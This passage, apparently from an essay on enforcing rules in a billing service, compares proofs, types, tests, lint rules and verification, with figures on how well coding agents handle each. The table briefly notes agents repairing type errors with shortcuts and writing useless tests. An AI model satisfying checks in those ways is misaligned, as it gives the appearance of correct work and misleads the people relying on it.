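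Proofs also rest on software that nobody has proved correct. Ten agents wrote a Lean version of the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which Claude ran the library 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs. Claude found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a crash in the part of the library that reads archives, which the agents hadn't verified, but no memory errors in the library's own code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a false proof.

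The specification may be the biggest obstacle to proving a billing service correct. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. A billing service also spends much of its time exchanging data with a database and a bank, and the proof would have to assume how they behave.

| Method | A rule that suits it | Main cost | How well agents handle it |
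|---|---|---|---|
| Protected types | Only approved invoices reach `pay` | Updating every caller when the rule changes | They repair most type errors, sometimes with a shortcut |
| Ordinary tests | Half a cent rounds to the even cent | They cover only chosen inputs | They write them easily, including useless ones |
| Property-based tests | Refunds never exceed the payment | Somebody has to state the property | The best found 83% of planted bugs |
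| Run-time checks | The month's payments stay within the budget | Errors appear only when the program runs | They write them easily but may forget to call them |
| Lint rules | Only `payments.ts` contacts the bank | Upkeep and false alarms | They usually fix what a rule reports |
| Refinement types | A single refund never exceeds the payment | Extra annotations, and proofs that the solver can't find | They supplied the missing hints in 92.7% of similar Dafny programs |
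| Full verification | No sequence of calls captures a reservation twice | A complete specification and long proofs | They completed 27 of 43 small codebases |

### Which rules to put into the types

A rule is worth putting into the types if it is stable, harmful to break, easy to state and relevant to many callers. Rules 1 and 2 meet all four conditions. Tenants and users will remain different things, a mix-up can expose a customer's data, each rule fits in a sentence, and dozens of functions read invoices.

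Rule 3 qualifies once the company has settled how approvals work. Until then, a run-time check inside `pay` is easier to change. Rule 4 is costly to break, but if only one function in the service reserves payments, careful tests of that function may be enough. Rule 5 is harder to decide. One wrong cent does little harm, but thousands of wrong invoices might do more, and many functions calculate amounts.

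The $50 limit for small bills is not stable enough to put in a type, because somebody will want to raise it. It should be a setting that `pay` reads at run time. The monthly budget is easy to state, but it depends on the database, so the types can only ensure that the check happens.

Phoenix suggests fixing a mistake by hand the first time, adding a type or a safe library function the second time, and adding a lint rule the third. This avoids types that nobody needs, and it works well for mistakes like the extra cent. It works poorly for rule 2, where the first mistake may show one customer's invoices to another. Krentsel and colleagues would instead match the effort to the risk, which in the billing service means writing `TenantAccess` before an agent writes its first report.
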